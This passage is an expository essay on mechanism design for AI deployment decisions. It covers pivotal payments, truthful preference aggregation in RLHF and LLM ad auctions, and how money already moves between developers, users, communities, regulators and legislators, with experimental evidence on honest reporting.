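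Uncertainty about other people's valuations doesn't always prevent collusion. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The paper interprets its results as showing that no efficient, strategyproof auction resists very simple collusion, even when buyers don't know what the item is worth to each other. The developer of a prescription service and its largest customers may know each other's finances quite well.

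### Charging for influence over training

Several researchers have proposed charging parties for the influence their reports have on a model through training. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, but their 1/*k* bound applies only to methods without payments. If rewards can be measured in money, pivotal payments make honest reporting optimal and still let the designer choose the behaviour with the highest total reward.

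In the earlier example of a balanced and a fast reply, the labeller who cares about speed could get the fast one by pretending to dislike caution. With pivotal payments, the lie would gain that labeller ¼, but they would have to pay ½, which is how much the fast reply would hurt the labeller who cares about caution. If both are honest, the service gives the balanced reply and the cautious labeller pays ¼, because the other labeller alone would have chosen the fast reply.

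Sun and colleagues extend pivotal payments to the case of a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible replies. The company trains for the highest total reward, weighted by group size, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. If it puts some value on every reply but likes some more than others, it gains by understating the value of its least favourite reply, whatever the others report.

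The payment formula includes the penalty in the others' welfare. A group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, so it can't gain by inflating its membership, as some campaigns do in public consultations. The proof requires the objective to be a sum, so it doesn't cover methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off labeller.

Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because the company has to train one extra model per group to find out how well the others could have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, because a group's own report affects those versions. It could also stop the extra training runs early. Honesty would still be each group's best strategy, but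 the company might sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B. In one task, one simulated group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. Exaggerating its size or preferences got a group a model it liked better, but also raised its payment enough that honesty was the best choice in every case they reported. The test used two simple lies and a limited set of blended models. It supports the calculations but gives little evidence of how real organisations would respond.

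The model also limits how large a stake anyone can report, because each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same limit applies to people who find a reply annoying and to people for whom it is dangerous.

### When the best outcome is hard to find

Pivotal payments guarantee honesty only if the rule finds the outcome with the lowest total loss. Suppose the regulator's intensity is 5 and a faulty search returns 60 instead of 80, which makes the total loss 180 instead of 120. A regulator that could get 80 by misreporting would reduce its own loss plus its payment by 60. The best review share is easy to find, so this problem is more likely to arise when the rule has to choose a language model, which is a harder search.

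*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents an auction called MOSAIC, in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's replies. The system generates candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that advertisers value and that an ordinary model would be likely to give. As the number of candidates grows, the random draw approaches the best possible draw.

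MOSAIC replaces pivotal payments with a formula from the economist Jean-Charles Rochet. The formula bases each advertiser's charge on how the rule actually responds to reports, so honesty is optimal on average even with few candidates. An advertiser may still pay more for a particular reply than it is worth to them. Users don't submit reports. The platform represents their interests by keeping replies close to the ordinary model's, and decides how much that closeness counts. Soumalias and colleagues propose the method for other decisions too, but only where charging money is reasonable.

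*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier auction in which advertisers bid to influence each successive token, a word or part of a word. Each advertiser bids a single number and makes a payment similar to that in a second-price auction. Soumalias and colleagues point out that advertisers can easily manipulate this auction if they can misreport the language models that represent their preferences. An advertiser might also pay for most of a sentence before a later "not" reverses its meaning.

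### Paying for feedback

Other schemes pay people for information. In *VickreyFeedback* (2024), four language models bid to supply replies for a training set, and the buyer uses a second-price auction to get good data within a budget. When the scheme has no other check on quality, it assumes longer replies are better, which is a poor assumption for a service that needs clear warnings. The auction sets a price for the data but doesn't settle whose preferences the model should follow.

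*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes older "peer-prediction" methods, which use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. These may help with careless labellers. But a developer that wants to change the trained model has more at stake than a labelling fee, so the payment would have to exceed what it gains from changing the model.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the facility-location model. Each labeller reports a set of probabilities showing how strongly they favour each reply, and the rule combines these sets into one. A labeller's loss is the distance between their own probabilities and the combined ones, plus a charge designed to make honest reporting optimal. Like the payment for the midpoint, the charge requires a known exchange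 rate between distance and money.

Most labellers find it easier to choose between options than to state their losses in money. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) therefore use pairwise choices to estimate each person's losses, then calculate pivotal payments from the estimates. A person's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of questions. This resembles the guarantee for the median of estimated weights, but with payments the model's possible behaviours don't need to fill a box.

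The method infers how much someone cares from how consistently they choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling a person's consistency raises their chance of choosing an option worth 1 more than the alternative from 73% to 88%. A designer who didn't know that their consistency had doubled would think the option was worth 2 more, and could mistake a careful labeller for one who cares more. Landolt and colleagues assume that the designer knows each person's consistency. They tested the method on a simulated electricity market, where consumers' costs have a natural money value, but the harm from a badly worded medical warning is harder to price.

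A party might also have an AI agent submit its reports. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proves that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. The usual proof that an auction is truthful holds preferences fixed and compares the honest report with every possible lie. That comparison needs a single honest report, which doesn't exist if the agent's preferences change with the wording of the prompt.

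### Payments when parties have evidence

Pivotal payments can also reward false reports when the parties disagree about facts. Suppose the regulator has private evidence about the service's error rate. If it exaggerates the rate, heavy review appears to benefit the developer and the users more than it really does. The cost that the regulator imposes on them then looks smaller, so the regulator pays less. The earlier proof fails because the regulator's report now changes the calculation of the others' losses.

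Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, prove that payments based only on reports can't always produce the best outcome when parties have both private preferences and private evidence. They solve this by choosing the outcome from the reports but setting the payments later, once data are available. For the prescription service, the parties could choose a review share now and calculate the charges after observing the error rate, so that exaggerated evidence would no longer reduce the regulator's bill.

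If the later data reveal the true error rate, no party can gain by lying as long as the others are honest, even after it learns what they know. This is weaker than strategyproofness, and with imperfect data it usually holds only approximately, though the approximation improves as data accumulate. The chosen level of review may also affect how much data there is. Physicians will catch fewer errors if they review 10% of prescriptions than if they review 80%, so the charges would be least reliable when the parties had chosen light review.

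## Does money already move between the parties?

Developers, users, regulators and legislators already pay one another, often in large sums, although the basic facility-location model assumes that they don't. Pivotal payments would require each party to pay the amount set by a formula. As of late 2026, hardly any of the money around AI deployment is paid this way.

### Why the theory leaves money out

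Procaccia and Tennenholtz gave technical, ethical and legal reasons for excluding payments. They wrote that payments were hard to implement online, mainly because of security and banking problems. For the ethical and legal reasons, they drew on Schummer and Vohra (2007), who pointed out in *Mechanism Design without Money* that people must make many political decisions without transferring money. The law also forbids paying for organs, although patients with willing relatives may arrange swaps. Procaccia and Tennenholtz thought the same reasons could apply when a facility-location rule sets something like a tax rate. But they accepted that money is sometimes available, and mentioned research on cost sharing, where payments are part of the problem because a group installs a facility and splits the bill.

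The technical reason for ruling out payments has mostly disappeared. AI companies charge millions of people by card every month and bill businesses for the amount of text they process. Paying large numbers of people is feasible too, since a recent copyright settlement covered more than 482,000 books. Security is still a problem. If a designer shared surplus money equally among users, someone with ten accounts would get ten refunds, so the designer would still have to check identities.

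The ethical reason for ruling out payments depends on who gets paid and for what. Few people object when a patient pays for a prescription, but most would object if the agency responsible for patient safety sold its report on the review share.

No statute bans payment for AI deployment decisions in general, the way statutes ban payment for organs, but some laws restrict particular payers and recipients. In American medicine, the Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals or purchases that a federal health programme funds, so the developer of the prescription service couldn't pay clinics to send it Medicare patients. Federal agencies can spend only what Congress has appropriated, and they must normally hand over any money they receive to the Treasury. In the earlier example, a regulator that cared five times as much as the others owed a pivotal payment of 100. A federal regulator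 couldn't pay that without authority from Congress.

### Developers and users

Most users who pay an AI company pay a fixed price. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their standard subscriptions at $20 a month in 2023 and have since added more expensive plans. The price depends on the plan a user chooses, not on any opinion the user gives about how the model should behave.

A choice between plans can still reveal an honest preference. Suppose the prescription service sold one version with 10% advance review for $20 a month and another with full review for $45. A user would pick full review only if it was worth at least $25 more to them, and would gain nothing by pretending otherwise. This works because each user's choice affects only their own service. It doesn't help when the same review rate must apply to everyone, because then each user would like the others to pay for the extra physicians.

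Prices also affect the peaks that users report. Suppose a physician's review costs $10 and the service passes the cost on. Review then adds $3 to the average prescription at a 30% review rate and $8 at 80%. Users who would want 60% if review were free might want only 30% when they have to pay for it. The median rule still works if each further point from a user's ideal hurts at least as much as the one before. Adding a constant charge per point then leaves the user's preferences single-peaked, and the user can safely report the new peak, which already takes the price into account.

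Large customers can also bargain over the model's behaviour. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the department demanded that the company drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The department could threaten to take its business elsewhere, so it had no need to exaggerate its peak to a neutral rule. The people whom surveillance would affect had no part in the contract.

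Developers also pay people for feedback, which looks more like a payment for a report. The fee usually covers the labeller's time and is the same whichever reply they prefer, so it gives them no particular reason to be honest or dishonest. Quality checks can change that by making pay depend on the report. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train its 2022 InstructGPT models, and chose them partly by how often their judgements agreed with those of its own researchers. This is a sensible way to find careless workers, but it also gives a labeller who wants to keep the job a reason to report what they think the company would prefer, even if they prefer something else.

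### Authors and publishers

In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and writers and publishers whose books it had copied from pirate websites. The company will pay about $3,000 per book, and rights holders had claimed about 91% of the books covered, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The money compensates them for piracy. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of them.

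Payments under the settlement therefore don't depend on whether authors wanted Anthropic to train on their books, or how much they minded. An author who would have accepted $100 gets the same amount per book as one who would have refused $100,000. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that some rights holders objected that the payout was too small, but the judge rejected their objections. A payment like this can discourage other companies from downloading pirated books, but it can't reveal what any author would have reported, because it depends only on what Anthropic did.

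Licences come closer to the payments the theory requires. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book to let a technology company train on their work for three years. Authors could accept or refuse. When the price is fixed, an author's best strategy is to accept if it is higher than the lowest amount they would settle for and to refuse if it isn't, whatever other authors do. This assumes that no better offer will follow, since an author might otherwise refuse in the hope of getting more.

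This is an example of money producing honest answers about AI, but it depends on the developer being able to train on one author's book and leave out another's. A deployment setting such as the review share applies to the whole service, so it can't be 10% for the developer and 80% for a regulator. If the developer had to buy everyone's consent to a single review share, each party could hold out for most of the gain, and a party that barely cared could claim to care a great deal.

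### Communities that host data centres

For data centres, the facility in "facility location" is literal. The people nearby often want it somewhere else, and developers have begun to offer them money. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, describes a range of offers:

| Place | Offer |
|---|---|
| Saline, Michigan | $10 million from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies for a recreation centre |
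| Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50,000 bonuses for teachers from Meta |
| Ellis County, Texas | $15 million from Compass Datacenters for an animal shelter |
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 for every household from NorthPoint Development, if it can build |

The data centre near Saline will cost $43 billion, so the donation is about 0.02% of that. Other developers have made similar offers since. In October 2026 Digital Realty offered every household in De Soto, Kansas, $1,000 in utility and property tax credits for 10 years, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026). A month later, a developer proposing a data centre in Kline Township, Pennsylvania, agreed to contribute $15.5 million, partly for local nonprofits and farmland, according to Parker's *Kline data developer to pay $15.5M in Schuylkill* (2026).

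The Hazle offer is the most useful of these for testing the theory because its terms are simple. NorthPoint wants to build up to 15 data centre buildings on 1,300 acres. The township rejected the project on zoning grounds in November 2025, and NorthPoint went to court. In June 2026 it wrote to every household promising the $10,000 if the first building wins approval. About 4,500 households are eligible, so the payments would total $45 million, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). NorthPoint also promised $120 million over 15 years for the police and other local purposes, which brings the package to the $165 million reported in The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* (2026).

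The $10,000 depends on the outcome, so a resident who speaks against the project at every public meeting would get the same amount as one who supports it. This matters legally because American election law forbids buying votes but doesn't stop a company from offering a town a share of the benefits. NorthPoint also avoids the usual risk that someone takes a bribe and reports honestly anyway, because it pays only if it gets its building.

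The offer isn't a pivotal payment, though, because it isn't tied to how much each household loses. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4,000 households would each lose the equivalent of $2,000 from the data centre, and 500 right beside it would each lose $100,000. The total loss would be $58 million, more than the $45 million NorthPoint would pay the households. But 4,000 of the 4,500 households would come out $8,000 ahead, so if households voted, nearly 90% of them would have a reason to say yes. One resident who lives next to the real site made a similar complaint to reporters, saying the company was trying to drive a wedge between people like him and those a couple of miles away.

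NorthPoint could reduce the problem by paying more to households that live closer. It wouldn't have to ask them anything, because house locations are public, as positions were in the earlier hospital example. This solution doesn't carry over to the prescription service, because a developer's preferred review share isn't public.

Asking communities what they want would create another problem, because a community whose answer determines what it gets will naturally ask for more than it needs to accept the project. Hoplamazian reports that Maryland's energy office has told counties to draw up "wish lists" for data centre developers. American law also limits a local government's power to demand what is on such a list. Under US Supreme Court decisions, any money it requires in return for a building permit must have a real connection with the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them.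 A payment equal to the cost to the neighbours might pass that test more easily than a demand for an animal shelter.

Many Hazle residents call the offer a bribe, even though NorthPoint made it openly and to everyone. Some object to the amount, saying $10,000 wouldn't cover the fall in the value of their homes. Others say the company shouldn't be able to pay its way into the town at all, which is closer to the ethical objection Schummer and Vohra had in mind. Residents have also accused officials and the company of keeping details secret. In August 2026 the governor of Pennsylvania banned confidentiality agreements between local governments and data centre developers, which should make such deals harder to hide.

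President Trump thinks these offers work. In October 2026 he called on companies to pay host communities a "dividend", and said that very unpopular projects had become extremely popular after a financial deal (*Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities*, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, 2026). Two weeks later, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters' worries included electricity bills and local control.

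The votes are bad news for the industry, but they aren't a fair test of Trump's claim. Places where people already oppose data centres are more likely to hold such a vote, and places where a payment has settled the matter may never need one. Voters deciding on a general restriction also aren't told what a particular company would pay them. The Hazle case is more direct evidence that a large payment can fail to persuade people, though it is only one town, and some residents there were interested.

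Money also moves from the state to developers. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. That is about 220 times what Compass gave Ellis County for its animal shelter, so counting only developers' gifts would give the wrong direction of payment in Texas.

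Some companies have promised money to the public without tying it to any particular site. In October 2026, according to the same Reuters story, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, and Elon Musk pledged one SpaceX share to every child in America. These gifts may make people friendlier to AI companies, but they don't depend on anyone's report or on any deployment decision, so they don't pay people to report honestly or directly buy an outcome.

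### Developers and regulators

Developers pay regulators in two lawful ways, through fees and fines. In fiscal year 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $26,000 to review the most common kind of application for a new medical device, with a discount for small companies. The applicant pays whether or not the agency clears the device. The fee covers part of the review's cost and gives the company no reason to be more truthful about what it wants.

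Fines under the European Union's AI Act can be much larger. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, the ceiling is 7% or €35 million. These fines depend on what a company does. In the prescription example, they could make a developer carry out 30% review after a rule had chosen it, but they wouldn't affect what the developer reported beforehand.

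The Act also punishes false reports of fact. A provider of a general-purpose model that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to its questions faces the same 3% ceiling. Companies that mislead national authorities about other AI systems face fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. These fines are the closest thing in current AI law to a payment that induces truth. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion could gain €10 million by overstating how often its system agrees with physicians. If the authority imposed the full 3%, or €30 million, whenever it caught the lie, the company would lose money on average by lying if the chance of getting caught was above one in three.

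The same method can't make a party report its true peak. An authority can compare a claimed error rate with the records, but it has no record of the review share a company prefers. A developer that wants 30% and reports 10% has expressed an opinion, and to punish it, the authority would have to prove what its managers actually wanted. Fines for false information could still help a facility-location rule indirectly, by discouraging parties from distorting the evidence they share before they report their peaks.

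Bribery law prohibits the most dangerous side payment. United States law makes it a crime to corruptly give a federal official something of value to influence an official act, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act similarly bans bribing foreign officials. Britain's Bribery Act also covers bribes between private parties. In the prescription example, the developer would gain a lot from bribing the regulator, because if the regulator reported 10 instead of 80, the median would fall from 30 to 10, the developer's peak.

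The temptation to bribe the regulator grows with its power. Under the rule that lets the regulator tighten the requirement but never loosen it, an honest regulator gets 80% review. A bribed one could report 0, and the requirement would fall to the median of the developer's and the users' reports, which is 10% or 30% depending on the convention for taking a median of two. The bribe would lower the requirement by at least 50 points, compared with 20 under the ordinary median. Strategyproofness doesn't cover bribes, so preventing them depends on criminal law and on people willing to enforce it.

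### Developers and legislators

AI companies and their investors may lawfully spend money to influence the people who write the rules. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2026, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

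The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive gave the network $1 million and that the company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

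Much of the spending went to one Democratic congressional primary. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written an AI safety law, was a candidate. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million, which would be 42% of everything the networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

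This money is meant to change who gets to decide, which it can do without changing anyone's report. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Suppose Congress moved the decision about the prescription service from the state regulator, which wants 80% review, to a federal regulator that wants 20%. The three reports would then be 10%, 20% and 30%, so the median would fall from 30% to 20%, even though every party reported honestly and nobody took a bribe. Group strategyproofness does not prevent this, because it takes the list of parties as given.

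Election spending is also a poor measure of how much people care. Under a pivotal rule, a party pays only if its report changes the outcome. In the New York race, both networks spent money whether or not it changed the result, and much of one side's spending was a response to the other's. The amounts also reflect how rich the donors are, a problem that pivotal payments share.

It is doubtful that the money bought much. The most the industry spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But the money may have effects that election results don't show. Leading the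 Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, and its candidates there may remember who supported them. A state legislator who watched Bores face $8 million of hostile spending might also decide not to sponsor an AI bill, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

Election law requires super PACs to disclose their donors, but money can be hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the super PAC Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

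### What the payments depend on

| Payment | Lawful? | Who pays? | What does it depend on? | How does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Yes | User | The plan chosen | Reveals what users want for themselves |
| Enterprise contract | Yes | Business or agency | How the model will behave | Can buy a setting that affects others |
| Fee for feedback | Yes | Developer | Work done, sometimes agreement with others | Can reward guessing what the company wants |
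| Copyright settlement | Yes | Developer | Past conduct | Compensates and deters |
| Licence at a fixed price | Yes | Developer | The author's consent | Induces an honest choice about one's own work |
| Offer to a host community | Usually | Developer | Whether the project goes ahead | Acts as a side payment |
| Regulatory fee | Yes | Developer | Making an application | Covers costs |
| Fine for breaking a rule | Yes | Developer | Conduct | Enforces the outcome |
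| Fine for false information | Yes | Developer | A statement of fact | Induces truth where someone can check |
| Bribe to an official | No | Developer | The official's decision | Acts as a side payment |
| Lobbying and election spending | Yes, within limits | Companies and investors | Usually a politician's position | Can change who decides |

Only two of these payments reward honest answers to a designer's questions. Licences do so where each person can decide separately, and fines for false information do so where an authority can check the facts. A common review share meets neither condition, because the same number applies to everyone and only each party knows its own peak.

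A pivotal payment would also need institutions that don't exist, and a billing system would do almost none of their work. Someone would have to ask the developer, the users and the regulator to state their losses in money, calculate what each owed under a formula fixed in advance, and have the legal power to collect it. They would also have to send the money where it gave no party a reason to change its report.

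A side payment needs only two willing parties, and in ordinary commerce it can look like a discount. Suppose the developer's peak is a review share of 10%, the users' is 30% and the regulator's is 80%, so the median is 30%. The developer loses 1.5 per point of distance from its peak, and the other two lose 1. The developer could promise its users lower prices worth 25 if the review share came out at 10%. The users would then report 10%, because the price cut is worth more to them than the 20 they would lose from having less review. The developer would gain 30 from the lower share and give up 25 in the price cut. The regulator would end up 70 points from its peak instead of 50, and the parties' total loss would rise from 80 to 90. Such a price cut would usually be lawful unless a federal health programme pays for the prescriptions.

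The regulator could stop this deal with a counteroffer, as in the earlier example with five parties. Even if the developer offered all of the 30 it stands to gain, the regulator could outbid it for just over 10, which is less than the 20 that keeping the outcome at 30 is worth to the regulator. But an agency with no authority to spend money on the users' report can't make that counteroffer, so in practice the ban on payments restrains the regulator much more than the developer.

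## Should the rule include payments, or a substitute for them?

Unlike the median, payments can take account of how much each party cares and compensate the parties that lose. When the regulator loses 5 per point and the others lose 1, moving from the median to a rule with pivotal payments lowers the total loss from 270 to 120. But some parties can't pay, some people think safety shouldn't have a price, and in most laboratory tests of pivotal payments fewer than half of the reports were honest.

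### The case for payments

Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, calculate how much welfare majority voting loses by ignoring how strongly people care about the outcome. In their main example, people choose between two options that are equally likely to be better, and the value each person puts on winning follows a bell curve. In a very large group, majority voting achieves about 80% of the best possible total welfare, because a majority that cares little can outvote a minority that cares a lot.

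Goeree and Zhang would let people buy votes for a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. The option with the most votes wins, and each person gets a refund equal to the average of what the others paid. If three people buy 4, 1 and 1 votes, they pay 16, 1 and 1 and get refunds of 1, 8.5 and 8.5. All the money returns to the group, and the person who cared most has in effect paid the other two 7.5 each.

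Charging people the square of the number of votes they buy encourages them to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In a large group, each extra vote raises the chance of winning by about the same small amount, so its value to a person depends on their stake. The price of each additional vote rises steadily, so someone with twice the stake buys about twice as many. This argument doesn't work with only three parties, because one more vote may then decide the outcome or make no difference. The economist Glen Weyl independently proposed the same pricing and called it quadratic voting.

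In the laboratory, groups tried voting and bidding for 20 rounds and then chose one of them for another 20. Groups of three lost 22% of the achievable welfare under voting and 7% under bidding, while groups of eleven lost 28% and 13%. Eighteen of the 20 groups of eleven chose bidding. People with small stakes gained most, because of the refunds. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters told each participant how much money every outcome was worth, whereas patients would have to work out for themselves what a physician's review was worth.

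### Rich and poor parties

Willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as harm. Suppose the developer would pay 5 to avoid each point of distance from its peak, and the users and the regulator would each pay 1. With pivotal payments, the developer gets its peak of 10. But if a unit of money is worth five times as much to the users as to the developer, each point of distance may harm both equally.

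The designer can correct for this by counting the users' losses five times when choosing the outcome and dividing their charge by five. The outcome is then 30, and the users pay 16 to avoid a loss of 20. Honesty remains optimal if the designer sets the multiplier without asking the parties. If the designer asked, every party would have a reason to claim to be poor. A single multiplier also can't represent a users' association that has both rich and poor members.

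### A regulator that spends public money

A regulator would pay with taxpayers' money, and its officials wouldn't personally suffer from a bad prescription, so the intensity it reports is a judgement about policy rather than a loss of its own. Agencies already put money values on injuries and deaths when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so a regulator could still estimate the value of the harm each extra point of review prevents and report that as its intensity.

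A fixed budget is a more serious problem because it gives the regulator a reason to lie. Suppose the regulator's intensity is 5 but it can spend only 60. If it honestly reports its peak of 80, it gets a bill for 100, which it can't pay. If it reports a peak of 60 instead, the outcome is 60 and the bill is exactly 60. A patients' association with little money would face the same problem.

Charging the regulator may also conflict with its legal mandate. If its intensity were 1.5, pivotal payments would leave the outcome at 30, because the regulator would have to pay 2 for each further point. But a law that requires it to keep patients safe probably doesn't let it accept less safety because the price is too high.

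The designer can avoid both problems by letting the regulator set a minimum without paying, and using payments only for choices above it. With a minimum of 20%, the developer might want 20% and the users 30%. If the users lost 2 for each point below 30% and the developer lost 1 for each point above 20%, the outcome would be 30% and the users would pay 10. But if the regulator set the minimum at 80%, the developer and the users would have nothing to trade, because both want less than that.

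### Protections that are not for sale

Some people would object to selling a safeguard even if everyone were equally rich. In *Panik, Protest und Paralyse* (1995), Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues surveyed people in Switzerland who might be affected by a nuclear waste site. Procedures with elements of an auction were unpopular, but a large majority approved of giving the affected community authority over the decision. Lotteries don't necessarily avoid the objection. In *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (1997), Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey found that people accept lotteries only for choosing among options that are already efficient.

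Banning payments has a drawback too, because the losing parties get no compensation. Allowing payments but setting a minimum standard that nobody can pay to go below answers part of the objection to them, since money then affects only choices that the regulator considers safe. It won't satisfy someone who thinks every patient is entitled to a physician's judgement, because that person objects to trading the entitlement at any price.

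### Does compensation make people more willing?

The best-known evidence that offering money can reduce support also comes from Switzerland. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported a survey of 305 residents of places that might host a nuclear waste site. Without compensation, 50.8% were willing to accept the site, but the share fell to 24.6% when compensation was offered. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) adds that acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206 residents, and that the size of the offer made no difference.

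Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed this to motivation crowding-out, meaning that payment weakened people's sense of civic duty. Underhill's *Money That Costs Too Much* describes a similar concern among legal scholars that financial rewards may undermine professionalism. But an offer of money can also suggest that a project is more dangerous than people had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked the same people both questions in the larger survey, which may have strengthened that impression.

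Other surveys have found much smaller effects. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, a survey of 1,001 state residents, found that offers of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition.

Simora, Frondel and Vance ran a larger test in Germany for *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?* (2018). They asked 6,568 people how they would vote in a referendum on a new overhead power line near their home, and randomly assigned each person one of three offers.

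| Offer | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| No payment | 66.8% |
| Yearly payment to the community, for landscape protection | 65.5% |
| Yearly payment to the household | 62.6% |

The payments were €100, €250 or €500 per household. The community payment had no significant effect. Household payments of €100 and €250 significantly reduced support, but €500 didn't. When Simora and colleagues left out city residents, who are unlikely to live near a new line, none of the effects was significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these payments didn't raise support, but only weak evidence that they lowered it, and the votes were hypothetical.

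About 37% of the people who turned down an offer said they had taken it as a bad sign, while only 10% said it was too low. But Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found that community payments had a small positive effect in most EU countries, though not in Germany. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) reviews evidence that payments can strengthen people's other motives as well as weaken them.

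An offer that people take as a warning can change the peaks they report. Suppose the developer offers patients a discount for accepting less review. If the discount makes them think the service makes more mistakes than they had thought, their peak might rise from 30 to 50, and the median would rise with it. An independent report on the service's error rate, published before anyone mentions money, would give them less reason to guess it from the discount.

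These surveys tested payments for accepting a burden. A pivotal payment instead charges a party for affecting others, and charges can also backfire. In a field study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents picked up their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. A developer that pays for light review might similarly feel that it owes patients nothing more.

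### Do people report honestly under pivotal payments?

In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) had groups of five or ten people use the pivot process to decide whether to carry out a public project. Each person knew only what the project was worth to them. Fewer than 10% of bids were truthful, and Attiyeh and colleagues concluded that the process didn't deserve further practical consideration.

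Mori and Kawagoe (2001) blame the fact that, whatever the others report, some false reports do just as well as the truth. In the earlier example, a regulator with an intensity of 5 could claim 50 at no extra charge. To see why honesty is still the safest choice, the regulator has to consider every combination of reports the others might make. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47% when Mori and Kawagoe gave participants payoff tables.

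A designer should therefore give the parties a payoff table or a calculator as well as the formula. Even with these aids, more than half of the participants' bids were false. A company with staff economists would probably do better, but a patients' association might not.

Homma and colleagues compared pivotal payments with a simpler method in which each person offers a contribution and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. In their experiment, a project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other. If both reported honestly under pivotal payments, they would split the cost equally and the second person would pay a further charge of 1, which neither of them would receive. The first person would be 1 worse off than without the project. With contributions of 8 and 12, both would be 1 better off.

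In the laboratory, the contribution method was better than pivotal payments at raising participants' total earnings and avoiding individual losses. The 2018 paper found that pivotal payments led to the right decision about the project more often, but the published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports no significant difference on that measure. Each participant knew what the project was worth to the other, which makes it easier to agree on contributions.

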